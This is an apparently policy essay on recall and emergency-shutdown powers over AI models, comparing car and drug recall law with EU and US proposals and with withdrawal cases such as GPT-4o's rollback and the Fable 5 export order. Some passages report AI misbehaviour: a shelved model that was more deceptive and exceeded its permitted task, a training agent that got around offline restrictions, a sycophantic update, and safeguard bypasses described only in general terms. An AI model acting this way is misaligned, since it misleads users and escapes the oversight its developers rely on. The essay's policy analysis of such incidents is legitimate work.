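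Downloaded model weights are harder to recall than cars because they have no identification number and nobody registers their owners. NHTSA calculates a recall's completion rate by dividing the number of repaired cars by the number recalled, excluding those scrapped, stolen or exported. Nobody can calculate an equivalent rate for an open-weight model, because nobody knows how many copies exist or how many have been withdrawn. Download counts miss the copies that people make or pass on after downloading. These copies can also last indefinitely, while old cars are eventually scrapped.

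American regulators, like the EU's, use product law against companies other than the manufacturer. In July 2024 the CPSC decided that Amazon was legally the distributor of more than 400,000 dangerous items that other sellers had stored in its warehouses, so it had to help recall them. Amazon sued in 2025 to overturn the decision. Article 93 of the AI Act gives no such power over a cloud company that resells a model.

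A car manufacturer must start a recall itself once it finds a safety defect. The AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk AI systems to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that does not comply. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that the Act explicitly requires authorities to take measures such as recall only after serious incidents with these systems. After a serious incident with a general-purpose model, the provider must propose corrective measures, and the Commission decides whether to intervene.

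Customers are also worse off when a model is withdrawn than when a product is recalled. US owners of recalled cars are entitled to a free repair, a replacement or a refund. Under the EU's rules on consumer products, a company that recalls a product must normally let the buyer choose between at least two of these remedies. Article 93 gives the users of a withdrawn model nothing comparable. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over Fable 5, could still use Anthropic's other models, but no recall law entitled it to a replacement that would do the same work.

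### When is a model defective?

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) argues that the law already has tools for AI that does not work, because such failures resemble other product failures. The argument is convincing for a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, but less useful for a model that is dangerous because it works well. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them without departing from its design.

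Recall law can partly deal with this problem, because it does not require a malfunction. Autosteer worked as Tesla had designed it. According to Tesla's filing, the defect was that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. A regulator could similarly call a model defective if users could easily get around its safeguards. The government made this kind of complaint about Fable 5.

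The comparison is weaker on evidence of harm, because NHTSA could study hundreds of crashes, while nobody has published evidence that the Fable 5 bypass caused any damage. A safe version of a model is also harder to define. Autosteer's remedy made the warnings more prominent and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Anthropic's new filter also blocked some harmless programming requests, and a stricter one would presumably block more.

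In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) warns against treating every harm caused by AI as a malfunction. He argues that consumers who have been adequately warned of a product's inherent dangers do not expect it to be free of risk, and that treating every harm as a malfunction would in effect tax developers for falling short of perfection and discourage the safety work the law is meant to encourage. He is writing about compensation, but the point also applies to recalls. A model that answers millions of questions a day will sometimes answer one badly, and that alone can't justify withdrawing it.

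Another objection is that manufacturers keep redesigning their products to make them safer, and would face incalculable costs if each improvement obliged them to recall the previous version. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, gives this reason for its rule that courts should not impose a duty to recall a product without a government order. Bexis (2024) defends the rule on a blog about drug and medical-device litigation. AI companies release new models every few months, so they could make the same argument with more force. But the argument is against courts creating a duty to recall, and it leaves room for a regulator to order a recall.

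*A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) argues that the FDA should shift its emphasis from approval to monitoring after sale, because AI devices keep changing as they learn from use. In a Lawfare article, Sharkey proposes regulating AI in general like drugs and medical devices, with strict review before sale and lawsuits afterwards. Recall powers would support the monitoring she wants, because monitoring is of little use if the regulator cannot act on what it finds.

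The Lawfare article also notes that courts have traditionally distinguished products from services, and a hosted model looks much like a service. A model state bill that the Future of Life Institute (2026) published in July would settle this by declaring the most advanced AI models to be products and their developers manufacturers, unless someone else has substantially altered the model. The adequacy of a model's control mechanisms would be one factor in deciding whether it is defective. A developer without a reliable way to stop its model could therefore be liable for damage even in a state with no shutdown duty.

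Others want a procedure designed for AI. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) sets out a framework for responding when a released model proves dangerous. According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), the developer can limit particular users, the number of requests, a capability or a type of use before it shuts the model down. A car recall usually ends in one remedy for all the cars it covers, so having these options is an improvement for models that customers depend on.

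VERIK's unsigned editorial *The Recall That Was Issued* (2026), published three days after the Fable 5 order, makes the most direct call for a recall power. It argues that the government used export control because the United States has no recall law for AI models. In its view, a proper law would distinguish a narrow bypass that works equally well on rival models from a capability that could cause a catastrophe, set standards of evidence, require published reasons and allow an appeal. But the editorial overstates the contrast with cars by describing a car recall as a finding by NHTSA. Tesla agreed to both of its 2023 recalls before the agency had made any formal decision.

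### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union already treats software as a product for compensation claims. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive covers earlier ones. Under the new directive, a person can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property or the loss of private data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Claimants must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, though courts can presume either in certain cases. The Commission had also proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, but formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025 (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026).

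The directive's preamble mentions AI systems and says that software is a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. It does not mention general-purpose models by name. A model inside another company's product would probably count as a component, and the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in the software.

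A recall can affect a claim for compensation under the directive, although the directive does not empower anyone to order one. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider any recall or other safety intervention by an authority or the company. A withdrawal under Article 93 would probably qualify. According to the preamble, an intervention does not by itself create a presumption that the product was defective. Still, a provider might hesitate to withdraw a model voluntarily if claimants could cite the withdrawal against it. American courts generally do not allow claimants to use a company's later safety measures as proof of a defect, partly to avoid discouraging repairs.

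The directive's rules on updates have the opposite effect. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, as long as updates were within its control. A provider that knowingly leaves a dangerous bypass unrepaired in its hosted model therefore risks liability. The directive imposes no separate duty to supply updates and does not make a product defective merely because a better version exists.

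For downloaded weights, the provider could argue that it lost control when the user took a copy. The claimant could answer that the provider could still publish a corrected version, since the directive counts the ability to supply updates as a form of control. If the provider published one and the user did not install it, the preamble suggests that the provider would not be liable for the missing update.

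Businesses cannot claim under the directive. If AI agents broke into a logistics company, its customers might recover compensation for some kinds of harm, but the company would have to rely on other law. A software firm that lost revenue because a provider withdrew the model its product depends on would also have to rely on other law.

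## Whether a legal order is faster than a company's own withdrawal

Compensation comes only after a product has done damage. Preventing the damage requires withdrawing a flawed model in time, and one argument for legal powers is that a government would do this sooner than the company would.

A withdrawal has four parts: noticing the fault, deciding to act, switching the model off, and dealing with copies still running elsewhere. An order mainly shortens the decision, because an official's judgement replaces the company's. Switching off is engineering work and takes about as long whoever gives the instruction. An order can help with the remaining copies if the company, or someone else the authority can address, controls them. It can't speed up noticing the fault unless the authority finds it first.

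The authority often hears of a fault from the company itself. An order is then faster only if the company would otherwise have waited longer than it takes to report the fault, get a decision from officials and have the order take effect. In the EU example of a break-in on 1 February 2027, the provider would have to comply with an interim order by 26 February, so the order would save time only if the provider was going to wait more than 25 days. Under Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, the company would have 15 days just to report the incident.

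### An emergency rollback: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's best-documented emergency lasted less than a week. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the model's sycophancy clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what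 went wrong* reproduces a post of 29 April in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped to finish it for paying users that day.

OpenAI took about three days to notice the fault in its ChatGPT update, less than a day to decide to switch back, and about a day to do so. Because OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, it presumably had no copies elsewhere to withdraw.

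OpenAI could have noticed the model's flattery before the launch, when some expert testers told the company that its behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, users in a small trial liked the new version, and OpenAI had no test for flattery. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call". People tend to enjoy flattery, at least at first, so their ratings are a poor way to detect it.

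A regulator would probably have done no better. It would have seen the same encouraging test results and might never have heard the testers' doubts. To act faster than OpenAI after the launch, officials would have had to notice the flattery, judge it serious enough and issue an order within one weekend.

### Scheduled retirement: GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's later attempts to remove GPT-4o altogether were not responses to an emergency. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the company removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without a notice period. According to *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), one aim of GPT-5 was to spare users from choosing between models.

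Many users objected, and Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that some were leaving. On 8 August, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that by 12 August it was available by default to all paying users, and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

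OpenAI restored GPT-4o within five days, although it had admitted the week before that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. This doesn't prove that the model should have stayed off. Willison notes that losing such a model without warning could also upset people who rely on it for advice about their lives.

The lasting retirement of GPT-4o took effect on 13 February 2026, 15 days after OpenAI (2026) announced it. Some subscribers may have considered that short notice. The company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that it had improved the personality of its newer models in response to feedback from GPT-4o users.

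A legal order could easily be faster than a scheduled retirement, but there would usually be no reason to issue one, because the company delays so that customers can move and nobody's safety depends on the date. An order could save weeks or months if a company found a dangerous fault but handled it as an ordinary retirement, leaving the model running for the whole notice period. In an emergency rollback, the company has often decided before officials hear of the problem, so an order would save little time.

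### A decision before release: GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its permitted task. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persist with difficult work and making sure it asks before taking risky steps.

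Since no customer had the model, OpenAI had no public service to switch off and no outside copies to find. The company has not published how much time passed between the first worrying test and the decision. A government could hardly have acted sooner unless it had also been testing the model, and it is doubtful that Article 93 applies to an unreleased model.

OpenAI cancelled a launch planned for the weeks around its annual developer conference, so the decision presumably had some downside for the company. But cancelling a release is easier than withdrawing a model that customers have already built into their work.

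An incident during training that month, involving a different model, gives a more exact reaction time. On Sunday 20 September, an AI agent that was supposed to work offline got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, although the model was on its own computers and there were no customers to consider. OpenAI reported the incident publicly on 25 September, so an official who relied on that report would have learned of it five days late.

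### Company decisions and legal orders compared

| Case | Who decided | Problem known to them | Decision | Access ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, emergency rollback | OpenAI | 27 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 for free users, paying users to follow | Previous version ran instead |
| GPT-4o, first removal | OpenAI | No fault given as the reason | By 7 August 2025 | From 7 August 2025 | Back for paying users by 12 August 2025 |
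| GPT-4o, retirement from ChatGPT | OpenAI | No fault given as the reason | Announced 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026, or 3 April for some business uses | API access due to end 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled release | OpenAI | Date not published | Announced 28 September 2026 | Never released | No new date announced at the time |
| Fable 5, export-control order | US government | 11 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Back from 1 July 2026 |
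| ChatGPT in Italy | Garante | Date not established | 30 March 2023 | 31 March 2023 | Back on 28 April 2023 |
| DeepSeek in Italy | Garante | Questions sent 28 January 2025 | 30 January 2025 | App gone from Italian stores by 30 January 2025 | No return announced |

These cases show that a hosted model can go offline the same day under an order, and that a company can reverse a bad update within a week on its own initiative. They don't show which route is usually faster, because all the company decisions come from OpenAI and the orders concerned different faults. OpenAI also supplied its own dates. Companies have little reason to publish cases in which they knew about a fault for months and did nothing, so the public record probably makes them look quicker than they are.

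Even shutdown times are hard to compare. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline less than five hours after the letter, but it only had to disable two models. OpenAI's rollback took a day because it was moving ChatGPT's users to another version without interrupting the service.

The claim that orders are faster depends on four premises: companies delay when a withdrawal would be costly, authorities learn of faults in time, authorities can decide quickly, and an order stops copies that the company would have left running. Much of the evidence comes from the dispute over Fable 5, in which the government said it had asked Anthropic to act before issuing an order.

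### Whether companies delay when withdrawal is costly

The return of GPT-4o suggests that commercial pressure can quickly reverse a company's decision. OpenAI's quick decisions in April 2025 and September 2026 were comparatively easy, because it had an older version ready in the first case and no customers to disappoint in the second. A quick withdrawal would be harder if the model were new and popular, had no equal replacement, and had a fault that the company considered minor.

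The Fable 5 case comes close to this. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion and had filed to list its shares when the government asked it to act. Sacks accused Amodei of refusing to act and said Amodei had not considered the bypass a serious risk, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

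The two sides disagree about when the talks began. An official told Axios that they started early on Friday 12 June and lasted for hours. A person close to Anthropic, cited in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, said that officials first contacted Amodei at about noon, that he joined within 75 minutes, and that the company offered them other executives in the meantime. Officials said they were first told he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false". He then took part in three calls, and the models were still online when the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

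If the government's 90-minute deadline ran from 1 p.m., as Anthropic's side says, it ended at 2:30 p.m. If the company had agreed, the models could have gone offline more than seven hours before they did. A voluntary withdrawal is faster than an order unless the company refuses or hesitates.

Anthropic's refusal does not prove that it put money before safety. The order shortened a harmful delay if the bypass was as dangerous as officials believed, but a minor bypass would not have required a withdrawal. Anthropic's later tests of weaker models give its objection some support, although Anthropic ran them itself.

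An earlier request gives some support to the view that cost matters. Several weeks before the order, the government asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly complied. Losing one customer costs much less than withdrawing a flagship product, but Anthropic may also have found the concern about that customer more convincing.

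### Whether authorities learn of faults in time

The government learned of the Fable 5 bypass partly by chance. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's researchers had already told Anthropic about it when Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to speak to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day.

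Anthropic therefore knew of the bypass before the government did. Anthropic says that the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. If so, officials had access to the safeguards but learned of the bypass only when a private company told them, about two days after the release.

Officials also had trouble tracking who was using Mythos. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust* reports that they approved a list of 111 organisations for advanced access and later learned that about 50 more had received it. Officials said Anthropic took days to name them. A person close to the company denied that Anthropic had withheld a partner's name. Either way, the government could not object to customers it did not know about. The European Commission had a similar problem when it learned of some incidents at AI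 companies from the press.

Public bodies can find faults on their own if they have access and staff. The UK's institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which target an organisation through software or services it relies on. Mint notes that the attacks were simulated. The institute cannot order a company to withdraw a model, so its findings would save time only if they quickly reached an authority that can.

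### Whether authorities can decide quickly

Commerce sent its letter about a day after Jassy's call. But officials had begun considering export controls weeks earlier, after the dispute over Mythos users, according to The Spokesman-Review. People at the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency wanted to impose them, while others in the administration thought that too drastic. When Amazon's warning came, officials already had a legal tool in mind and decided to ask President Trump to authorise it.

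The decision might have taken longer without this preparation, and it certainly would have if Commerce had held a hearing and published its reasons. The Garante also acted within two days of questioning DeepSeek, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, though many other countries had already done so. By comparison, an urgent EU order in the 2027 example would take 18 days from the incident, most of them spent on reporting and assessment.

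A California proposal would avoid much of this delay. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a state report of 16 November 2026 that recommends letting officials halt a model if it poses an imminent catastrophic threat. The order would take effect immediately and a court would review it afterwards, whereas under SB 1047 the state would have needed a judge first. The developer could ask for a temporary injunction, and officials would have to lift the order once the danger had passed. The legislature would first have to approve the plan.

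Authorities can therefore move quickly when the law lets them act before hearing the company. That saves days, but a mistaken order also takes effect sooner. In June, customers went without Fable 5 for 19 days.

### Whether an order stops copies the company would leave running

Companies sometimes withdraw a model from one service and keep it on others. GPT-4o remained available through OpenAI's API after it left ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that business and education customers could keep using it for seven more weeks in Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that large customers can also turn some older models back on while they adapt to a new one.

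An order to withdraw "the model" could close all of these routes at once, but it would need careful wording. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's voice and image features use a base model similar to GPT-4o's but are not the model it retired, and an official might not know whether they have the same fault.

OpenAI left these copies running because it was retiring an ageing product and had no urgent fault to fix. It might well have stopped them all if GPT-4o had been dangerous. The case for an order is stronger where a company fixes a fault for the public but leaves paying businesses on the old version because those businesses want more time. This is easy to imagine, though none of the published cases clearly shows it.

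An order addressed only to the provider can also stop copies that other companies sell, as the June order did on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Neither an order nor a voluntary withdrawal stops copies that people have downloaded, such as copies of DeepSeek's open-weight model in Italy.

### What companies know and regulators do not

A company can see how people use its hosted model, while an authority usually sees only what the company or a complainant gives it. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to find and stop bypasses. It also knew how its filters worked and could train a new one to block the reported bypass method. In April 2025, OpenAI's change to the system prompt gave users some relief before the rollback began. An official who can only order a withdrawal may reduce harm more slowly than an engineer who can make a small repair.

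Outside experts also doubted the government's interpretation of the Fable 5 bypass. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists asked the government to lift its restrictions. Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report for Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had found software weaknesses by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

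Regulators are also short of staff. The EU's AI Office has 40 people working on AI safety, who have to follow every large provider. Anthropic says it doubled its researchers and engineers working on safeguards against cyber misuse in the month before it launched Fable 5, and it is now creating a team to watch for reports of bypasses around the clock. OpenAI's two emergencies both reached a crisis point on a Sunday. A regulator that wants to issue orders within hours would need staff on call at weekends too.

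Better information does not guarantee a better decision. OpenAI knew its testers had doubts about the update that made its model flatter users, and released it anyway. A regulator also doesn't need to know a model as well as its developer does, because it only has to judge one reported fault. It can ask rival companies or independent testers for help, as long as it allows for their commercial interests.

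An order is most likely to be faster than a company's own withdrawal when the company already knows about a serious fault but disputes its importance, and someone else has brought the evidence to officials. It is least likely to be faster when the company has found the fault itself and can return users to an older version.

### The threat of an order

Supporters of legal powers can answer that officials will rarely need to issue an order, because the threat of one makes companies act sooner. A senior official told Lawrence that Anthropic could have avoided export controls by engaging more seriously. Sources said the government had warned the company that Fable 5 would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

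The threat of export controls did not work in June. A person close to Anthropic told The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Spokesman-Review, that the government first made the threat on the Friday it imposed the controls. The company therefore had only hours to respond to a power that nobody had used in this way before, and it may not have expected the government to carry out the threat.

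Later threats should be more credible. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that, two weeks after the order, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 and kept it to the United States. But limiting a launch is easier than withdrawing a model afterwards.

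The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to connect with official pressure. OpenAI shelved the model 17 days after the European Commission's spokesman mentioned recalls, but attributed the decision to its own test results. A company would have behaved the same way whether it feared an order or was simply following its safety rules.

Threats can also make faults harder to discover. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warned that the June order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models, according to Nolan. Other companies may also become more cautious about sharing what they find. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked that their employer had "snitched" on Anthropic. If companies share fewer findings, officials may decide a few days faster but learn of the fault weeks later. Laws that require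 incident reports reduce this risk, but only if a company recognises something as an incident. Anthropic considered Amazon's finding minor and might not have reported it under such a law.

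## How much evidence an emergency order should need

Anthropic thought Amazon's finding was minor, while US officials thought it was an emergency, and no published rule set how sure the officials had to be before they acted. Lawmakers' tests for urgent orders use phrases such as "imminent hazard", which two careful officials could apply to the same facts and reach opposite conclusions.

### The standards in their own words

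| Power | Wording of the test | What officials need first |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation measures under Article 93 of the AI Act | "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level" | An evaluation of the model |
| Withdrawal or recall under Article 93 | "necessary and appropriate" | Nothing further stated |
| EU interim order | "prima facie finding of an infringement", with urgency due to a "risk of serious damage" | First evidence that the provider broke the Act |
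| Provisional order under the FRONTIER Act | "preliminary determination" of an "imminent catastrophic risk" | A stated preliminary basis |
| Order under the AI Kill Switch Act | "a covered incident has occurred" | A determination by the Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Suspension of a drug's approval | "imminent hazard to the public health" | The health secretary's personal decision |
| Commerce Department letter of June 2026 | No reason given in the copy Bloomberg saw | An unacceptable risk, under the regulation it cited |

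These phrases describe different things, and none states a probability. A "serious and substantiated concern" refers to the quality of the evidence, because the European Commission's text of Article 93 requires the concern to come from an evaluation. The test for an EU interim order depends partly on the provider's conduct, and a provider can break the Act with a fairly harmless model. "Imminent hazard" describes how close the danger is and leaves the health secretary to decide how much proof is enough.

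The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, may not set the strictest test, although its phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" sounds like it does. The bill requires only that the risk be "present or impending", so on a literal reading the catastrophe itself could be years away. A court might read the test more strictly, since "imminent" would otherwise add very little.

At a hearing, the Commerce Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a phrase the bill's definitions do not explain. The Secretary would also have to prepare a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the Secretary has published methods for making one. The Secretary could therefore avoid the assessment by not publishing any methods.

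The June letter, which Rozenshtein calls a "standardless export letter", gave Anthropic less to respond to than any of these tests would. Anthropic says the letter "did not provide specific details" of the security concern, and the department never publicly explained how the bypass met the test in the regulation it cited.

### A threshold for acting

One way to compare the tests is to ask how likely a danger must be before an order does more good than harm. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, H the harm per day if it is, r the share of that harm which withdrawal prevents, and C the daily cost of having the model off. Each day offline costs C whether or not the officials were right. It prevents r × H if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't, so on average it prevents p × r × H. An order pays when

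p × r × H > C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (r × H).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping the model offline costs $20 million a day, that the danger, if real, would cause $1 billion of harm a day, and that withdrawal would prevent half of that harm. Withdrawal would then prevent $500 million of harm a day if the danger is real, so its expected benefit exceeds its cost when the probability of real danger is above 20 ÷ 500, or 4 percent.

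A 4 percent chance that an order is justified is far below what most people would call proof. If officials always acted at exactly that threshold, 24 of every 25 orders would be mistakes, and the policy would still break even. A government with that record would probably lose public support long before the justified orders made up for the mistaken ones.

Officials can use the same numbers to decide when to wait for better evidence. Suppose a laboratory could determine in five days whether the model is dangerous, and keeping it offline for that time would cost $100 million. At a 10 percent chance of danger, this would prevent $250 million of harm on average, so officials should stop the model during the tests. At 2 percent, it would prevent only $50 million, so they should leave the model on.

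In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case for treating a fast suspension as the conservative choice, because officials "stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later". The argument is good when the danger is likely enough and the technical judgement does follow within days. Loveless finds the government's case persuasive but still asks how serious a vulnerability must be, who decides, and on what evidence.

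The threshold depends heavily on r, the share of the harm that withdrawal prevents. If rival models offer the same capability, most attackers will switch to one of them, and withdrawing a single model might prevent only 2 percent of the harm. That would be $20 million a day, exactly what withdrawal costs, so the threshold would rise to 100 percent, and the order would do no better than break even if officials were certain.

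Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 was in effect a claim that r was close to zero. If its tests correctly showed that weaker models could reproduce the results, it hardly matters how sure officials were of the danger. If Sacks was right that the bypass made a cyberweapon usable, and other models could not do the same, r and H were both large and a small chance of danger would have been enough to justify the order. Nobody disputed that the bypass existed, but the two sides disagreed about what it added. Officials could have tested much of that by giving the same tasks to rival models.

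Officials could raise r, the share of the harm prevented, by ordering every equivalent model offline. With five such models, the cost would be about $100 million a day, and if the orders together prevented half the harm, the threshold would fall from 100 percent to 20 percent. However, the orders would also cut off everyone's access to most of the leading models at once.

The scale for bypasses that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google could supply some of these values. It scores how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack needs, and how easily others could obtain the technique. The first score is roughly r, and the other three help to estimate H. But the companies writing the scale would also receive the orders, so a regulator would need to check the scores itself.

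### What the formula leaves out

The formula understates the harm that delay can cause, because it assumes that issuing an order a day late loses only a day's benefit, and some harm is irreversible. If a model helps someone build a biological weapon, withdrawing the model the next day does not undo that help. Where such harm is possible, officials have a reason to act on weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

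Withdrawal can also increase harm, because defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws. Anthropic says defenders make daily use of the level of capability described in Amazon's report. If a model helps defenders more than attackers, r is negative, and evidence about attackers alone cannot justify an order.

The daily cost is a total, so it doesn't show how the losses are distributed. Twenty million dollars might be a small nuisance spread across millions of people, or it might put a few firms out of business. Legion LegalTech told the court that its harm was existential. An interruption at a hospital could kill patients, and deaths are hard to combine with lost subscriptions in a single figure.

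Repeated use of the power has drawbacks that the formula does not count. Fortune (2026) suggested that the June order could make investors doubt whether Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in a recent funding round, could stay at the front of the field if the government kept singling out its models. Rozenshtein thought a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Companies may also tell officials less after each order. The formula also leaves out a possible benefit, which is that a few justified orders might make providers more careful before a release.

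H is probably the hardest value to estimate. In the example, the threshold would fall to 0.4 percent if H were $10 billion a day and rise to 40 percent if it were $100 million a day. An official who wanted to act could nearly always find a value that justified acting. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what officials need to find out than for deciding a case.

The FRONTIER Act contains a similar calculation but does not apply it to emergency orders, and its test for those orders does not mention benefits. The calculation is whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this is the benchmark for the independent organisations that assess the largest developers.

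### Objections to fast powers

A vague test makes political misuse easier, because officials can describe almost any decision as meeting it. Rozenshtein points to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and to reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. He says the facts remain murky and does not claim to know the motive.

The worry predates this administration. In June 2024 Jay Obernolte, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, questioned President Biden's commerce secretary about new AI reporting rules based on the Defense Production Act, a law he said Congress had intended for wartime. *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), from the free-market Americans for Prosperity Foundation, makes the same objection. The FRONTIER Act's rule that no other law may be used to stop a model over catastrophic risk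 fits that complaint.

A sudden order also disrupts whatever depends on the model, including the autonomous agents that Greenberg Traurig mentions. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records could leave them in a worse state than if it had never started. This objection is weaker when customers can switch to an older model, as Anthropic's could in June, and much stronger when an order covers everything a provider sells.

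Anthropic's broadest objection is that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It believes no provider can make a model completely resistant to bypasses, so if one narrow bypass justified an order, every model could be subject to one. Most models would stay on sale if the decision instead depended on how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do. Commerce hasn't published its standard, so outsiders can't tell which one it applied, and Anthropic has an interest in describing the harsher one.

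### Safeguards

Publishing the grounds for an order would let outsiders check whether officials treat companies alike. A letter from the Office of Rep. Latta, on managing the software flaws that AI discovers, asks for "clear, consistent criteria" for expanding, limiting or delaying access to models. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to justify any passage withheld from a published order. The AI Kill Switch Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, requires a report to Congress after an order but no public statement of reasons. Some secrecy makes sense, since publishing an unrepaired bypass would teach it to attackers. On the first day, officials could still publish the kind of danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and withhold details of the bypass until the provider has fixed it.

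If an emergency order expires quickly, officials have to gather evidence while the model is off. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act lapses within 45 days, and the Secretary cannot issue another against substantially the same use unless the facts are materially different. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the European Commission's rule on interim orders sets an end date. Forty-five days is a long time for a popular model to be unavailable. In June the government and Anthropic took two weeks to reach the first partial exemption. A limit of about two weeks, renewable once on better evidence, therefore seems workable.

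Outside assessment is most useful if it starts before the emergency, because testers who already know a model only have to examine the new fault. Amodei has called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The Decoder reports that the tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. The FRONTIER Act's independent organisations could do this testing for the largest developers, but the bill lets the Secretary issue a provisional order without any technical assessment.

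That bill is weakest on quick court review, because judges usually could not review an order until it was final. The federal district court in Washington would then have to set a schedule within ten days of a lawsuit, and could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The bill could instead let a judge review a provisional order within a week while the model stayed off. This would not slow the emergency response, though the judge would have little time to understand the technical evidence.

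The formula clearly supports trying a restriction before a full withdrawal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a filter costs users $2 million a day and prevents 40 percent of the harm, while withdrawal costs $20 million a day and prevents 50 percent. The filter is worth using once the chance of danger exceeds 0.5 percent. Withdrawal costs another $18 million a day and prevents another $100 million of harm if the danger is real, so it is worth the extra cost only if the chance of danger exceeds 18 percent, compared with 4 percent if the filter were not an option.

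Both House bills allow partial restrictions. An order under the FRONTIER Act can cover particular users, purposes or means of access, and can depend on whether the developer has installed specified safeguards. In June the government also relied on limited access for Mythos 5, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that it did the same for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Such limits may prevent less harm than officials expect, because people can get around them. The letter from the Office of Rep. Latta mentions reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos through an outside vendor.

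### Who supports such a power

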